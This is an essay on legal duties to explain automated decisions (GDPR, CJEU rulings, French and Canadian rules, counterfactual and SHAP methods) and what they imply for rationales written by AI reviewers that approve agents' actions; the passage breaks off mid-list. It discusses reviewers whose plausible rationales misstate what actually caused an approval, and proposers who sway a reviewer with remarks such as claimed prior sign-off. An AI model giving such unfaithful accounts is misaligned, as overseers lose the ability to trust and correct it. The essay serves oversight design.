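# Legal duties to give reasons for automated decisions, and what they imply for approvals by AI reviewers

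## Reasons, explanations and approvals by an AI reviewer

An AI reviewer is an AI model that examines an action before anyone carries it out and either approves or refuses it. The action may come from a person, but it often comes from another AI system. In that case, a proposer, such as an AI agent that maintains a company's software, suggests changing code, making a payment or deleting files. The reviewer reads the proposal and any other material its designers supply, then returns a verdict. An executor, which may be a third AI system or an ordinary program, carries out what the reviewer approves. When the reviewer approves an action, it usually writes a few sentences explaining why, called the approval rationale.

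Organisations use AI reviewers because AI agents can propose more actions than people have time to check. A person may therefore read the reviewer's rationale only afterwards, if at all, perhaps because something went wrong and an engineer, an auditor or a court wants to know why the reviewer approved the action. There is no agreed standard for what a rationale should contain or how far anyone should trust it. Law is an obvious place to look for one, because legislators and judges have long had to deal with powerful people whose thinking nobody else can observe. One of their main answers has been the duty to give reasons, which requires decision-makers to state why they decided as they did. Some of these duties now cover decisions by machines.

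*Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) describes decision systems in which agenda setters fix the goals, rulemakers turn the goals into criteria and adjudicators apply the criteria to single cases. Strandburg argues that explanations in such a system also need to pass between its members and up to whoever oversees them, because anyone who is delegated a task may pursue something other than the goals they were given. Most of the debate about explaining AI is instead about explanations to the affected person. In Strandburg's terms, an AI reviewer is an adjudicator. The company sets the goals, someone writes the review policy, and the model applies the policy to one proposal at a time.

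Mashaw's *Reasoned Administration* (2007) distinguishes reasons that officials give bottom-up, to superiors, legislatures and courts, from those they give side-to-side, to officials at the same level, and top-down, to the public. An AI reviewer mostly gives its reasons for an approval bottom-up, to the organisation that deployed it. Data protection and credit law require reasons to be given top-down, to the person affected by a decision, so the content they require may not suit a reader who wants to supervise the decider.

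### Four things that people call an explanation

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder of old backup files. The reviewer approves, and writes that the files are older than the company's 90-day limit for keeping backups and that no running program uses them. A month later, someone asks for an explanation of the approval.

One possible reply is a justification, which shows that the decision was right or at least permissible. Here it consists of the 90-day rule, the age of the files and the fact that nothing depended on them. Someone who had never seen the reviewer work could write it, and it would be just as good if the reviewer had decided by coin toss. A causal explanation identifies what produced the verdict. Suppose the proposal also said that a senior engineer had already agreed, and the reviewer would have refused without that remark. The causal explanation must then include the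 remark, whether or not it was a good reason to approve.

The company might instead hand over the record, which is the material the reviewer had when it decided, including the proposal, the list of files, the backup policy and the results of any checks. The record contains no argument for the decision, but other people can test the rationale against it. If the list of files gave no dates, the reviewer could not have known how old they were. Or the company might describe the system in general, including which model does the reviewing, what instructions it has and how often it errs in tests. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, compare such a description to explaining how to bake a cake, which means giving the rules without any particular cake in mind. They reserve the word "explanation" for an account of how a decider got from particular inputs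 to a particular conclusion.

Lawyers do not always keep justification and causal explanation apart either. The Legal Realists, a school of American jurists, held that judges often sense the right outcome first and then search for legal support. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, considers some version of this close to the mainstream view. On this view, a judicial opinion sets out the rules and precedents that support the result, and these may differ from what moved the judge. For that reason, Schauer thinks people exaggerate the importance of candour in opinions. Expecting an approval rationale to report the true cause of the approval therefore means expecting something that courts do not reliably provide.

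There is still a good reason to ask what caused an AI reviewer's verdict. The reviewer may judge thousands of proposals, and its overseers want to know what it will approve next. If a remark about a senior engineer tips the verdict, other proposers could get approval by including a similar remark, and a sound justification about 90-day retention would not reveal this to the overseers.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it matches human reasoning, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process behind the decision. The rationale about the backup files is plausible, and every statement in it may be true, but it is not faithful if the reviewer approved because of the engineer's supposed agreement. "Approved because a senior engineer had reportedly agreed" would be a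 poor justification, but it would be faithful, and an overseer would learn more from it. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that technical vocabulary may persuade a layperson where a doctor would spot the flawed reasoning.

### What reasons are for

The duty to give reasons does several jobs in law, and they carry over to an AI reviewer unequally.

A duty to give reasons disciplines the decider. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a welfare benefits case, the US Supreme Court required the official to state the reasons for the decision and indicate the evidence behind it. Mashaw reads this as a guard against sham hearings, since the reasons have to relate to what came up there. Judges, too, talk of a judgment that "will not write" when they cannot find the legal support for it. If a language model settles on a verdict and then composes the rationale, writing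 the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. If it has to reason first, the reasoning may affect the verdict, though not always for the better. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite experiments in which asking for an explanation made a model's answers less accurate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that the need to explain can also improve or worsen a human decision.

Having to give reasons also imposes less discipline when reasons take no effort to write. Justice Thurgood Marshall, arguing in a 1972 dissent that government should explain itself to job applicants, wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist." A language model can also give reasons easily when none exist. Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to have a Google AI service draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts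 and documents, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee reviews each draft and signs or revises it. Pasquale worries that referees under pressure to be productive will rubber-stamp whatever reads well. No data from Nevada yet support this prediction, but the incentive is clear, and it would be at least as strong for a person who skims an AI reviewer's rationales.

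Reasons also let the affected person contest the decision. In a 1987 case about a worker's freedom of movement, the European Court of Justice held that the authority must give its reasons for a refusal so that the worker can judge whether it is worth going to court. This purpose hardly applies to approvals. The proposer got what it asked for, so it has nothing to contest, and the customers whose data was in the deleted folder will probably never hear of the decision.

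The checking function transfers better to AI reviewers. A court cannot tell whether an agency considered the right things unless it knows the basis of the decision. Mashaw describes how judges in the United States and the European Union have come to assess whether a decision was reasonable by asking whether the agency can demonstrate a reasoning process, and how EU judges have pressed hardest for this on the most technical subjects. They lack the expertise and the authority to remake the choice themselves. The overseers of an AI reviewer may be in a similar position when the proposals are numerous or difficult. The weakness of the method is that it rewards articulate explanations, which language models are very good at producing.

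Finally, giving a reason commits whoever gives it. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995), and again in a later book, that this is because a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they will carry one whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason therefore takes a position on cases it has not yet seen. Schauer compares this to promising, since others will rely on what the court has written. The commitment limits a court's freedom in later cases, which is one motive for giving narrow reasons or none. Courts can also break the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce racial restrictions in property deeds, because enforcement would turn private discrimination into state action. It then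 declined to apply that reason to wills, trusts and trespass.

By the same logic, the reviewer that approved the deletion because the files were past 90 days and unused should approve the next deletion that meets both conditions. But a model that starts each review afresh has no memory of its earlier reasons, and it can produce different outputs from the same input. The commitment holds only if the organisation stores the reasons and compares them with later verdicts. That would be worth doing, because overseers could then test the reviewer without seeing inside the model, by finding other cases that a stated reason covers and checking whether the verdicts agree.

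Mashaw believes that the deepest ground for the duty is respect, rather than any of these practical benefits. In his view, officials who give no reasons treat people as objects of administration rather than as rational agents who can assess what officials do to them. Pasquale, who holds a similar view, concludes that in many cases a human must do the reasoning as well as sign the text. One authority for this is the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, where a minister had relied on a summary of submissions about sacred land. The judges held that the minister had to know what the submissions contained and personally form a view of them. Pasquale also argues that a language model merely predicts the next word, but the conclusion does not depend on that, because even a very capable model is not the official to whom the legislature gave the task. The objection to leaving the reasoning to a model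 has force where a public body decides someone's benefits. It has much less where a company's AI reviewer approves deleting the company's own files, so the case for requiring reasons there has to rest on their practical benefits.

### Carrying legal duties over to AI

Doshi-Velez and colleagues, a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, made an early proposal to apply legal standards of explanation to AI. They looked at when US law requires people to explain their decisions and found that the situations vary widely but the required content is fairly constant. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases were decided differently or two different cases were decided the same way. They concluded that AI systems could usually meet this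 standard and that the law should, for now, hold them to roughly the same standard as humans.

Their method tests explanations against the AI system's decisions instead of relying on the system's own account of itself. For an input *x*, the system produces a decision *ŷ*. A separate explanation system supplies a simple rule that people can understand, which makes its own prediction *ỹ* for the same input. The explanation is faithful in the neighbourhood of that case if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree for *x* and still agree when *x* changes slightly. One can measure how often an explanation system is faithful and find the cases in which it is not. An approval rationale, by contrast, comes from the reviewer itself and has no such measurement. One could still probe the reviewer in a similar way, by deleting the remark about the senior engineer and running the review again.

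Explaining an AI reviewer's approval after the fact takes planning. A doctor who wrote nothing down can often give the reasons for a diagnosis later, but Doshi-Velez and colleagues stress that an AI system keeps only what its designers have arranged to store. If someone asks a current language model a month later why it approved something, it will readily answer, but the answer is a new text, and nobody can check it without the stored inputs.

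Three bodies of law provide most of the precedents. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people rights over solely automated decisions, which are decisions made by automated processing alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. These rights include a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, a phrase that the EU's highest court interpreted in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment.

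United States credit law requires a lender that refuses credit, or changes its terms unfavourably, to send the applicant or customer an adverse action notice. The notice must state the principal reasons for the decision in specific terms.

Under US administrative law, a court can set aside a public agency's decision as arbitrary and capricious if the agency did not consider the relevant factors or explain its choice rationally. The court works from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had at the time, and is wary of post hoc rationalisations, which are reasons the agency gives afterwards to defend itself. Lawyers are already asking how this test applies to AI, and *Machine Rulemaking* (2025), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers the difficulties that arise when agencies use machine learning to write rules.

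Five questions bring out how these regimes differ and how much of each could apply to an AI reviewer.

1. What triggers the duty? Most of these duties arise when someone receives an unwelcome decision, and an approval is usually a welcome one. Even courts leave a great deal unexplained: by Schauer's count the US Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions in its 2006 term and decided 73 cases with full opinions, and it typically gives no reason for turning a petition down.
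2. What must the reasons contain? It could be a general description of the system, the main factors in one case, or a reply to each serious objection.
3. Must the reasons be true of the process that produced the decision? If a good justification is enough, a merely plausible rationale will pass.
4. Who checks? An applicant, a regulator and a court differ in how much of the record they can see and in how much they know about the subject.
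5. What follows if the reasons fail? A court can send a decision back to an agency and have it think again. With an AI reviewer there may be nothing to send back, because the executor can have deleted the files within a second of the approval.

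## The right to an explanation in EU data protection law

The GDPR has applied since 2018. Under the regulation, a data subject is the person whose data an organisation uses, and a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use it. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions and sets out safeguards for the people they affect, and Articles 13, 14 and 15 require organisations to inform those people. None of these four articles contains the word "explanation", and lawyers disagreed for years about whether they created a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the main point in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract.

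### Which decisions count

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision. Recital 71, in the regulation's preamble, gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment in which no human takes part. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but impose no duties. The article itself does not distinguish refusals from approvals, and whether it applies depends on how the decision affects the person.

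Controllers can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision, but only if that person's involvement is genuine. The EU's data protection authorities said in guidelines revised in 2018 that a token gesture is not enough and that the person needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a 2023 ruling on drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber pointed to the staff who had reviewed the cases, but the court thought their part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Even when Article 22 does not apply, Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation of some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI systems.

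Article 22(2) makes exceptions for solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself provide suitable safeguards. Article 22(4) sets stricter conditions for decisions based on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

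Credit scoring exposed a gap in this scheme. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman whom the court papers call OQ, she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. On this view nobody owed OQ a useful explanation, because SCHUFA had not made the decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

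In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The referring German court had found that a poor score led to the refusal of a consumer loan almost every time. The CJEU also read Article 22(1) of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle on such decisions, which binds controllers even if the person never invokes it.

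The same reasoning could cover an AI reviewer. Suppose a bank's AI agent proposes to close a customer's account and an AI reviewer approves the proposal. Because no person took part, this is a solely automated decision with serious effects on the customer, and the reviewer's approval does not change that. If the bank adds a clerk who confirms nearly everything the reviewer approves, then on the logic of *SCHUFA* the reviewer's verdict probably still counts as the decision. But deleting a folder of old backups would hardly ever affect anyone so seriously. When it doesn't, Article 22 does not apply and the GDPR gives nobody a right to an explanation of the approval.

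### The dispute over whether the right existed

Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to inform people without waiting for a request. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. In both cases it must disclose that it makes solely automated decisions, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the significance and likely consequences for the person. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to the same information on request. Under Article 12 the controller must answer concisely and in plain language, normally within a month. A person who receives an automated refusal therefore gets an account of it only on request.

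Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that the regulation gives people only a limited right to general information about automated decisions. They distinguished an account of how a system works from an account of why it reached one decision, and information given before a decision from information given afterwards. Articles 13 and 14 apply when a controller first collects someone's data, before there is a decision to explain, so they can only require a description of the system. Article 15 repeats their wording, which suggests that it means the same thing, and its phrase "envisaged consequences" also refers to the future. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision already reached. The European Parliament had wanted to include one in an article, but the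 final text left it out.

Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that this person needs at least enough to use the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that one could describe a system fully without explaining its decisions. If the same inputs always lead to the same output, anyone who knows the rules and the inputs can work out why the system reached its decision.

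That last argument is strong for a scoring formula but weaker for a language model, which may give different answers to the same question and whose workings nobody can write down as a set of rules. A general description of such a model leaves most of the individual decision unexplained. The argument about purpose does not depend on the kind of system, and it is the one the CJEU later adopted.

### The ten-euro phone contract

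In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a woman the judgment calls CK, because a credit agency's automated assessment indicated that she could not be relied on to pay ten euros a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order and claimed a trade secret. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found against it. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the court held that this was not enough for her to understand how the score had come about.

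The agency told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment that led to the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy.

The 2019 decision was final, yet CK learned nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, considered that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and this time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to establish what the agency had to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

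- the personal data that the agency had used to build the factors in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the agency had assigned to CK on each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK check all this, the expert wanted the agency to add a list of the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and the six months after hers. She could then have seen whether the stated rule accounted for other results. But the list would have contained other people's data, and the agency regarded its method as secret. The Vienna court asked the CJEU for guidance. It feared that controllers could give people false information if people had no means of checking it.

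The CJEU answered in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain the result (paragraph 58). Some language versions of Article 15 require useful or relevant information, others require significant information, and the German and English words can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. Turning to the purpose of the right, it reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. With the help of recital 71, it concluded that Article 15 contains a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. Wachter and colleagues had been right that the recital alone could not create such a right, but the Court found it in Article 15, where Selbst and Powles had looked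 for it.

The word "actually" means that a controller cannot meet the duty by giving reasons that would have supported the decision but did not produce it. The GDPR therefore requires, at least on paper, a faithful explanation and not merely a plausible one.

The Court then limited how much detail the controller has to give. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible (paragraph 59). Much of the expert's list would fail for that reason if the agency handed it over unchanged. CK can still use the ordinary right of access to personal data, in the same article, to see the data that went into the score and the resulting credit profile. A controller may not claim that its system is too complicated to explain. As one way to balance detail with clarity, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far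 different personal data would have led to a different result (paragraph 62).

It also dealt with the contradictory scores. If they differed because the agency never gave CK the profile it made for the phone operator, the right of access entitles her to that profile. Whatever the reason, the agency must explain the difference between the two results, if the Vienna court confirms there was one, and describe how it arrived at the result that led to the refusal (paragraph 65). An overseer could ask for the same explanation whenever a stored approval rationale does not match the material the reviewer had before it.

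The Court held that a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see (paragraphs 74 to 76). Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret. The Court held this incompatible with the GDPR because a member state may not fix in advance the outcome of a balancing exercise that must be done case by case. Protecting secrets also cannot justify telling the person nothing.

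The standard is demanding, but the system for checking compliance is thin. The Court did not give CK everything she would need to verify the explanation herself. Regulators can verify it, because they have the power to obtain all the information they need from a controller, but somebody usually has to complain first. A company that infringes people's rights under these articles can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the person can sue for compensation. However, nothing in these articles cancels a decision because the explanation was poor. More than five years after CK won a final judgment in her fight for an explanation, the case went back to Vienna to determine what the agency still owed her.

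Dun & Bradstreet had a calculation rule that its staff could presumably have described in ordinary language. A company that leaves decisions about people to a language model has more difficulty explaining them. Its engineers cannot identify the principles the model applied by inspecting it, and the model's own rationale is poor evidence of those principles, because experiments show that such rationales can omit factors that changed the decision. Since complexity does not excuse the company from giving an explanation, it would have to test the model to find the principles, or use a system it can explain.

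### Counterfactual explanations and what they leave out

The Court's suggestion in paragraph 62 closely resembles a proposal by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018) in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that the loan was refused because the applicant's annual income was £30,000, and that it would have been granted at £45,000. Wachter and her colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change to get a better one, and they thought counterfactuals could do this without the controller revealing its algorithm.

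The method treats this as a search. Let *x* be the applicant's data, *f* the model and *y′* the outcome the applicant wanted. The task is to find data *x′* that are as close as possible to *x* and for which *f*(*x′*) comes out at *y′*. In practice one looks for the *x′* that minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term penalises a result that misses the desired outcome, and the weight λ increases until the miss is small enough. The second term is the distance between the real and the imagined applicant. It divides the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies in the population, then adds up the results. Without this division, a change of a thousand pounds in income would count for far more than a change of ten years in age, just because of the units.

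A hypothetical phone company gives applicants 10 points for every 1,000 euros of monthly income and 5 points for each year at their current address, up to five years, and deducts 20 points for an unpaid bill. Applicants need at least 30 points to get a contract. One applicant earns 2,000 euros a month, has lived at the same address for two years and has one unpaid bill on file. This applicant scores 20 + 10 − 20 = 10 points, so the company refuses the contract.

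The applicant would have had 30 points and a contract without the unpaid bill, or with an income of 4,000 euros and everything else unchanged. Both counterfactuals are true, but they are not equally useful. If the bill belonged to a previous tenant, the applicant could have the record corrected and apply again the next day, but a letter that mentioned only income would not reveal the bill. The company can choose which counterfactual to send, and it has little reason to choose the one that invites a challenge. The search formula does not remove this discretion, because the closest *x′* depends on how the distance measure weighs a bill against an amount of money.

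A sufficient reason, which is a set of facts that fixes the outcome whatever the other facts are, fills part of the gap. Here the income of 2,000 euros and the unpaid bill are together a sufficient reason for the refusal, because even the full 25 points for the address would leave the applicant at 25. This explanation includes the bill and shows that a different address would not have changed the outcome. Unlike the counterfactual, it gives the applicant no guidance on what to do next.

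*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2020) examines further assumptions. A counterfactual changes a number in a data file, but a person who doubles their income by taking a new job may also have to move, and lose points for the new address. The advice also holds only as long as the company keeps the same model. And since a counterfactual takes the rule as given, it doesn't show whether the rule is fair. An applicant might want to object to points for staying at one address, but neither of the two statements about income and the bill would reveal that such points exist.

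Counterfactuals are more useful to someone overseeing an AI reviewer than to a rejected customer. The overseer wants to know what would have turned an approval into a refusal, and does not have to rely on the company to choose one answer. Rerunning the backup review several times without the remark about the senior engineer gives evidence of how the reviewer behaves, whereas its own statement that the remark made no difference does not.

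### Whether technical explanation methods meet the standard

Controllers with complicated models often rely on explanation software. One widely used method, SHAP, takes the difference between a person's score and the average score of a comparison group and divides it among the factors that went into the score. In the phone example, suppose that the average applicant earns 3,000 euros and has lived at the same address for three years, and that one in five has an unpaid bill. The average score is then 30 + 15 − 4 = 41, which is 31 points above our applicant's. SHAP attributes 10 of those points to income, 5 to the address and 16 to the bill.

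Suppose the applicant is instead compared with people of the same age, who on average earn 2,000 euros and have lived at their address for two years, and among whom unpaid bills are as common as before. Their average score is 26 points. SHAP now attributes the whole 16-point gap to the applicant's unpaid bill and none of it to income. The rule, the applicant and the arithmetic are the same in both cases, and only the comparison group, which the company chose, has changed.

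Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this kind of ambiguity makes methods for explaining a model's individual outputs after the event unsuitable for legal transparency duties when the explainer and the recipient have opposing interests. Different methods give different explanations, each has settings that somebody must choose, and for a complicated model there is no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. The company can therefore pick the explanation that suits it, and the customer cannot show that it is wrong. They were less worried about developers who use the same methods to debug their own models, since developers have no reason to mislead themselves.

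The later judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* strengthens the objection in their paper. A list of contributions that changes with the comparison group is hard to describe as the principles "actually applied". It may be plausible without being faithful, as Herrewijnen and colleagues use those words.

Bordt and colleagues object mainly to explanations that the interested party produces unsupervised, so their objection is much weaker if somebody checks. Where a company uses explanation software, a regulator can demand access to the model, repeat the analysis with other settings and ask why the company preferred its own. The software is not always needed, since the CJEU did not prescribe a method and asked only for an account that an ordinary person can understand, which need not reproduce the whole calculation. For a simple points system, the controller can state the rule in words. These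 arguments are less convincing for the most complicated models, where two settings may give conflicting answers and the regulator has no better way than the company of telling which one is true. An honest explanation would have to report the conflict, which might not help the customer much.

### What people receive when they ask

Studies of real requests suggest that many controllers did not meet even a modest reading of the duty. For *An Empirical Investigation of the Right to Explanation Under GDPR in Insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven Swedish insurers, which together covered between 90 and 95 per cent of the market, how they set home insurance premiums. The answers varied in form, including lists of factors, worked examples and descriptions of the logic, and at least three probably came too late to comply with the regulation.

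Dexe, Franke and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Explaining Automated Decision-Making*. Volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 insurers about their premiums, and again the answers had shortcomings and omissions. They traced some of the variation to the language versions of the GDPR, whose words for "meaningful" can be read differently. Three years later the CJEU required explanations to satisfy all these meanings at once. Insurers that gave thin answers were not necessarily breaking the law. The study predates both *SCHUFA* and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, so an insurer could still argue in good faith that a general description was enough. It is also debatable whether setting a premium is a solely automated decision with significant effects.

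Turki (2026) reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that Uber drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers. Turki adds that, according to a study by the European Trade Union Institute, planned changes to the GDPR would weaken employees' data protection rights, partly by changing the rules on refusing such requests.

### Reform as of December 2026

The European Commission proposed these changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU digital laws. Its version of Article 22 would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that controllers may make such decisions, but only under the existing three exceptions. It would also let a controller treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

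European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights organisations, objected in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The change of form probably matters less than EDRi fears, because a decision outside the three exceptions would still be unlawful. The change to the necessity test matters more. Under the 2018 guidelines, automation is unnecessary if less intrusive and equally effective means exist, and a human decision-maker is the obvious candidate. Without that comparison, many more lenders and employers could rely on the contract exception. They would still have a duty to explain their decisions, and people would depend more on that duty for protection.

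The member states, negotiating in the Council of the EU, did not accept the proposal unchanged. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) text of 21 May, returned to the article and appears to restore the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. Its recital keeps the Commission's point that a decision may be automated even if a human could make it. If several automated solutions would work equally well, the controller should use the least intrusive.

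The same Council of the EU draft narrows a change to access requests that could have weakened the right to an explanation more than anything in Article 22. The Commission wanted controllers to be able to refuse a request, or charge for it, when someone abuses the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Read strictly, that might have covered drivers who asked why Uber had deactivated them so that they could bring an employment claim. The Council draft instead requires the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, such as making the request solely to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation.

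EU ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Rudl expects the European Parliament to adopt its own position in February. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments. Negotiations between the two institutions cannot begin until the Parliament has adopted its position (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). For now, Article 22 applies in its original wording, as interpreted by the CJEU.

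The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, has already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act keeps the stricter rule mainly for decisions that use sensitive data.

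## Laws that list what an explanation must contain

The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about an automated decision but leaves controllers and courts to work out what that includes. Some jurisdictions list what an explanation must contain. France has had a list since 2017, Canada's federal government has one for its own departments, and rules in Colorado and California take effect on 1 January 2027. These lists are the closest thing in law to a template for explaining an AI reviewer's approval, although their drafters had decisions about benefits, jobs and loans in mind.

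### The four items in French law

France's Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration covers individual decisions that a public body takes on the basis of an algorithm. Under Article L311-3-1, which dates from 2016, the decision must carry a notice that an algorithm contributed to it. Anyone who asks must then receive the rules that define the algorithm and the main features of how the body used it. Article R311-3-1-2, in force since September 2017, lists what the reply must contain, in intelligible form:

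1. the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution to the decision;
2. the data and their sources;
3. the parameters and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation;
4. the operations that the algorithm carried out.

Suppose a city allocates nursery places by points. It gives 10 points for each parent in work, 5 for a sibling already at the nursery and 1 for each month on the waiting list. A family gets 18 points, but the last place goes to a family with 22. If the parents ask why, the city must tell them that software ranked the applications and an official confirmed the ranking unchanged. It must say that it took their employment status from last year's tax return. It must also tell them that they received 10 points for work, none for a sibling and 8 for waiting, and that the software added up the points and sorted the list.

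Both parents now have jobs, so the correct total is 28. The third item shows the mistake and the second shows its cause. A general description of the points system would have shown neither, nor would a statement that the family needed four more points.

The French duty is broader than the GDPR's in two respects. It applies even when an official makes the decision with an algorithm's help, and it applies whether or not the person was refused, so the family with 22 points can ask for the same information. But it binds only public bodies and has exceptions for matters such as defence, public security and the investigation of offences. A person who gets no answer within a month can go to the commission that handles disputes over access to administrative documents, and then to court.

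Parliament also exempted the algorithms that some French universities use to sort applicants from Parcoursup, the national admissions platform. It wanted to protect the secrecy of the selection committees' deliberations. In 2020 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, accepted the exemption on condition that each institution publish its selection criteria afterwards and state how far it had used an algorithm.

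### When an authority has to master its algorithm

Two years earlier, in decision 2018-765 DC, the Council had reviewed a bill that allowed public bodies to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. It upheld the bill because of its safeguards. The person must be able to appeal to the public body, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm may not process sensitive data. A public body also may not base a decision solely on an algorithm if a legal secret prevents it from disclosing how the algorithm works, whereas most laws on explanations allow a shorter explanation in that case.

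The bill also required the authority to master the algorithm and any changes to it, so that it could explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it had processed their case. The Council concluded from this, in paragraph 71, that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. Since July 2020, a solely automated decision has been void if it lacks the required notice, but a poor answer to a later request does not make it void.

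A language model in ordinary use does not revise its own rules. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and these stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. An authority that tested and approved one version, and used only that version, could reasonably claim to have validated it. The ban would be more of a problem if the model kept notes on earlier cases and followed them in later ones without anyone approving the notes, or if a supplier replaced the model without telling the authority.

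The duty to explain is the greater obstacle. An authority could satisfy a literal reading of "parameters and weights" by handing over all the model's weights, but the family would learn nothing from them. The French decree uses "parameter" to mean a criterion, such as the number of working parents, whereas in machine learning the word means the weights themselves. The authority could also disclose its instructions to the model and the model's written rationale, but neither would establish which criteria counted in this case, or how much.

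The Council tied mastery of a system to an explanation that the individual can understand, and test statistics are not one. A French authority is therefore probably not allowed to let a language model decide such cases alone, even if extensive tests show how the model behaves. One could object that the Council was worried about algorithms that drift, and that such tests are enough for mastery, just as doctors prescribe some medicines on the basis of tests without knowing how they work. Under the likelier reading, the authority could still use the model for a narrower task, such as reading an income figure from a letter, and have an ordinary program calculate the points.

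### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that oversees the federal administration, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive is a management policy for federal departments, not a statute. It covers systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using such a system, a department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, about the system, its data and the people it affects. The resulting score places the system at one of four levels, from Level I for brief and easily reversible effects to Level IV for irreversible and perpetual ones.

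The duty to explain rises with the level. At Level I, the department need only give a general explanation of common results, which it can publish on a website. At Level II, a person who has lost a benefit or service, or faces regulatory action, can request an explanation. At Levels III and IV, the department must send an explanation with the unfavourable decision. The immigration department's automated approvals therefore do not trigger the duty to explain individual decisions.

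A 2023 revision of the directive listed the contents of an explanation:

- the system's role;
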